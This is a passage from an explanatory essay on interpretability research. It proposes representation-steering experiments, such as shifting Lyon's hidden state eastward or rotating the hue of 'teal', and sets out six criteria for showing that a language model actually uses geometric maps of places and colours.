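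Their other example is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Swapping the supposed carry changed the answers as predicted, for example from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64. But removing the two dimensions involved only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model may have compensated for the loss, but it could evidently add without those dimensions.

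Researchers testing colour or distance can avoid much of this trouble by fitting the edit only to hidden states and map coordinates, without using the model's answers. They can then check the edit on questions not used in the fitting.

### Moving Lyon

Suppose a researcher collects hidden states for several thousand towns and fits a smooth surface $s(\varphi, \lambda)$ through them, which gives the typical state for a town at latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$. The edit adds the difference between two points on the surface to Lyon's own state:

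$$\tilde h = h + s(\varphi, \lambda + \Delta\lambda) - s(\varphi, \lambda).$$

At Lyon's latitude a degree of longitude is about 77.6 km, so moving the city 500 km east requires a $\Delta\lambda$ of 6.45 degrees.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a precedent for steering across a surface like this. Researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed a language model a random walk over them, from which it had to work out which words were neighbours. Edits along a surface fitted to the model's hidden states moved its predictions smoothly along one axis of the grid, with little change along the other, while straight-line edits made the predictions jump. Steering across the real map is harder because the model learned about towns in training, not from the prompt, and the hidden state for a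 town contains much besides its position.

If the model uses the position to work out distances, the edit should have these effects, rounded to the nearest 5 km:

| Shift east | Real place nearby | Distance to Paris | Distance to Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | Lyon | 390 km | 340 km |
| 125 km | Albertville | 460 km | 215 km |
| 250 km | Biella | 550 km | 95 km |
| 375 km | Bergamo | 650 km | 50 km |
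| 500 km | Verona | 755 km | 165 km |

The Milan column is the most useful, because the distance falls and then rises as Lyon passes north of the city. A direction that only made the model write larger numbers would raise both distances. A parasite that joined "east" to one fixed change in the output would also have trouble producing this column, since the same edit has to lengthen one distance while shortening the other. Lyon's population and the spelling of its name should not change.

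Changing only the country label would have different effects. The edit crosses the border into Italy after about 150 km, and the surface probably carries information about countries as well as positions. If the model had only a label for Lyon's country and a list of facts, then after the label changed from France to Italy it might still give the distances it memorised for Lyon, 390 km to Paris and 340 km to Milan. Or it might give distances typical of a well-known Italian city, such as Rome, which is about 1,105 km from Paris and 475 km from Milan. In both cases, the distance to Milan would not fall, and any change would come in one jump at the border.

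Moving Lyon west gives a cleaner comparison. A shift of 300 km puts it near Limoges, still in France, and should raise the distance to Milan from 340 to 640 km and reduce the distance to Paris from 390 to 360 km. Researchers could fit the surface for this edit to French towns only. The country label should then stay the same, so a model that relied on it should give the same distances as before.

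The country that the model names is less informative than the distances, since the model may store the country as a separate fact.

Researchers should use only questions that the model answers fairly accurately before any edit. They should also ask for an immediate answer, so that the model can't write out Lyon's coordinates and calculate the distances from them.

### Turning teal

For colour, the researcher changes the hue and keeps everything else fixed. The standard web colour called teal has CIELAB coordinates of about (48, −29, −8). Its hue angle is 196 degrees, and its distance from grey, called chroma, is 30. Rotating the hue by an angle $\delta$ gives

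$$a^* = 30\cos(196^\circ + \delta), \qquad b^* = 30\sin(196^\circ + \delta),$$

while the lightness stays at 48. As with Lyon, the researcher would move the hidden state along a surface fitted to the states of many colour words, following the curve of the hues. Ordinary colour names are better for this than hex codes, which already contain coordinates.

The first task is to choose whether the colour is more like sea green, at (52, −40, 20), or steel blue, at (52, −4, −32). These are the predicted CIELAB distances:

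| Change in hue | To sea green | To steel blue | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° towards green | 15 | 50 | sea green |
| 20° towards green | 21 | 43 | sea green |
| none | 31 | 35 | sea green, narrowly |
| 20° towards blue | 41 | 25 | steel blue |
| 40° towards blue | 51 | 15 | steel blue |

The choice should switch after only about four degrees towards blue, and the model's probabilities should change gradually on either side of that point. If the model had only a list of names, we would expect its choice to switch only when the name changes, and its probabilities to stay the same everywhere else.

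In a second task, the model has to give the colour halfway between teal and a dull rose of the opposite hue, with the same lightness and chroma. Without the edit, the midpoint is grey. If the edit turns teal 40 degrees towards blue, the midpoint becomes a greyish purple, and if it turns teal 40 degrees towards green, a greyish yellow. The edit adds no purple or yellow direction to the state, so it should not produce these answers if it only promotes the word "blue" or "green". The prompt must specify the halfway colour rather than a mixture of paints, because paint mixing doesn't follow CIELAB.

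To test naming, the prompt could ask what someone who doesn't know the word "teal" would call the colour. The answer should move towards "green" or "blue" with the edit. Comparisons of lightness shouldn't change, so teal should still be lighter than navy. What the model writes about the duck called a teal shouldn't change either.

### What the edits have to satisfy

Editing a representation can change a model's answer for many reasons, so a changed answer alone proves little about whether the representation is meaningful to the model. A test that met six requirements would rule out most of the other explanations.

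1. The response must be graded. Larger shifts should produce larger changes, by about the predicted amounts, which rules out a simple swap of labels. Getting the order right isn't enough, as the uneven jumps in Heinzerling and Inui's birth years show.

2. The same edit must work across tasks. One shift of Lyon should change its distances, its compass directions from other cities and the choice of the nearest city, all consistently with one new position. This rules out an edit that merely promotes certain words or numbers, and it is also the best protection against a mapping that fits only the answers used to build it.

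3. Unrelated abilities must survive. This rules out general damage, and also the wholesale replacement of one city by another. In *MIB*, half the questions ask about the attribute that the researcher has swapped and half about something else, so replacing the entire hidden state fails completely.

4. Random edits of equal size must not have the same effect. Otherwise the result may only show that the model is sensitive to large disturbances. A tougher comparison would use a surface fitted to the same towns with their coordinates shuffled within each country. It would have the same ingredients as the real surface, but the wrong map.

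5. Edited states must stay within their normal range, to rule out effects that never occur when the model reads ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily a swap can break this rule. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. They found that three common kinds of edit all pushed states away from the natural ones. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. For Lyon, researchers could check that the edited state is no further from the states of real towns than those are from one another.

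6. Misplaced states must predict the model's natural errors. If Lyon's unedited state lies 100 km too far east, the model should underestimate the distance to Milan by about 100 km and overestimate the distance to Bordeaux by a similar amount. This rules out a pathway that exists only under editing, because here nobody edits anything.

The last requirement needs care, because an apparent misplacement may come from an error in the fitted surface rather than in the model. One solution is to ask the model for Lyon's distance from about ten cities and calculate the position that best fits its answers. Researchers can repeat this for many towns and compare each calculated position with the one they read from the hidden state. The two sets of errors should match in size and direction. Moving a misplaced state to the correct position should also correct the model's answers.

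Exact matching is too strict for answers in kilometres, since 750 km would count as wrong when the prediction was 755. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead average the size of the mismatch over many edits. They also disturb the parts of the system that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. For Lyon, this would mean changing the part of the state that holds its population and checking that the distances stay the same.

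Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations they already knew, including a simulated processor and a gas. In six further experiments with subtly wrong explanations, their own measure detected all six errors, while interchange accuracy missed several. Thirty edits were enough in most cases, but rare errors require more. If a hypothesis fails for one pair of towns in fifty, about 150 random edits give a 95 per cent chance of including such a pair. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't exclude contrived mappings, so researchers using it would still have to build the edit without the model's answers.

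### Reading a pass or a fail

If a model met all six requirements for Lyon and several hundred other towns, it would be very hard to deny that its later layers use the position encoded in the hidden state as a position. That conclusion would apply only to that model, the layers tested and the kinds of question asked. It wouldn't show why training produced the map or whether the model treats colours similarly.

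A failed test could have several explanations, depending on what the model does instead. If the distances change in one jump at the border, the model is probably using countries as categories. If every number rises together, the edit is probably acting on a direction for size in general. If shuffled and real surfaces have equal effects, the edit is probably just damaging the model.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may not use the position, but the researcher may also have edited the wrong layer or missed a second copy of the information. Researchers could reduce this doubt by first trying their procedure on the grid of arbitrary words, where edits are known to work, and by repeating the edit at every layer and every token of the name. If the procedure works on the grid but never on real towns, that is fairly good evidence that the model answers questions about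 distance in some other way.

The model might also respond in an orderly way that doesn't fit our map. Suppose that moving Lyon 500 km east changes all its distances as if it had moved 800 km. The model may be using travel times, or a map on which the regions that people write about most are stretched, so scoring it as having no distances would be a mistake. Colour words might likewise be arranged partly by which words can follow them, as the taxi model's intersections are arranged by legal moves.

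Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, suggest measuring a model's own geometry by counting two states as close if they lead to similar output probabilities. Their results apply directly only to states that set those probabilities in one step, such as the last hidden state, so researchers would need to adapt the idea for earlier layers. *Manifold Steering* found that, for months of the year, distances along a curve fitted to the hidden states had a correlation of 0.89 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with only 0.53 for straight-line distances. A simple comparison of hidden states can therefore largely miss an orderly geometry in the model.

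Researchers could estimate the model's own distances from its unedited answers about half the towns, and use them to predict the effects of edits on the other half. They would have to settle these predictions before making the edits. If they adjusted the estimated distances afterwards to fit the results, the test would have the same flaw that Sutter and colleagues exposed in tests that use a flexible mapping.

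If the model passed when distances were measured in its own geometry but failed when they were measured in ours, its later layers would be using distances of some kind. Cases in which geography and word statistics predict different results, such as London and New York, could show whether these are distances between places. Suppose an edit moves London 500 km west. If the model's map is a distorted map of the world, London's distance to New York should shrink by nearly 500 km. If the map reflects only which names occur together, the change should instead depend on how often the towns near London's new position are mentioned with New York.
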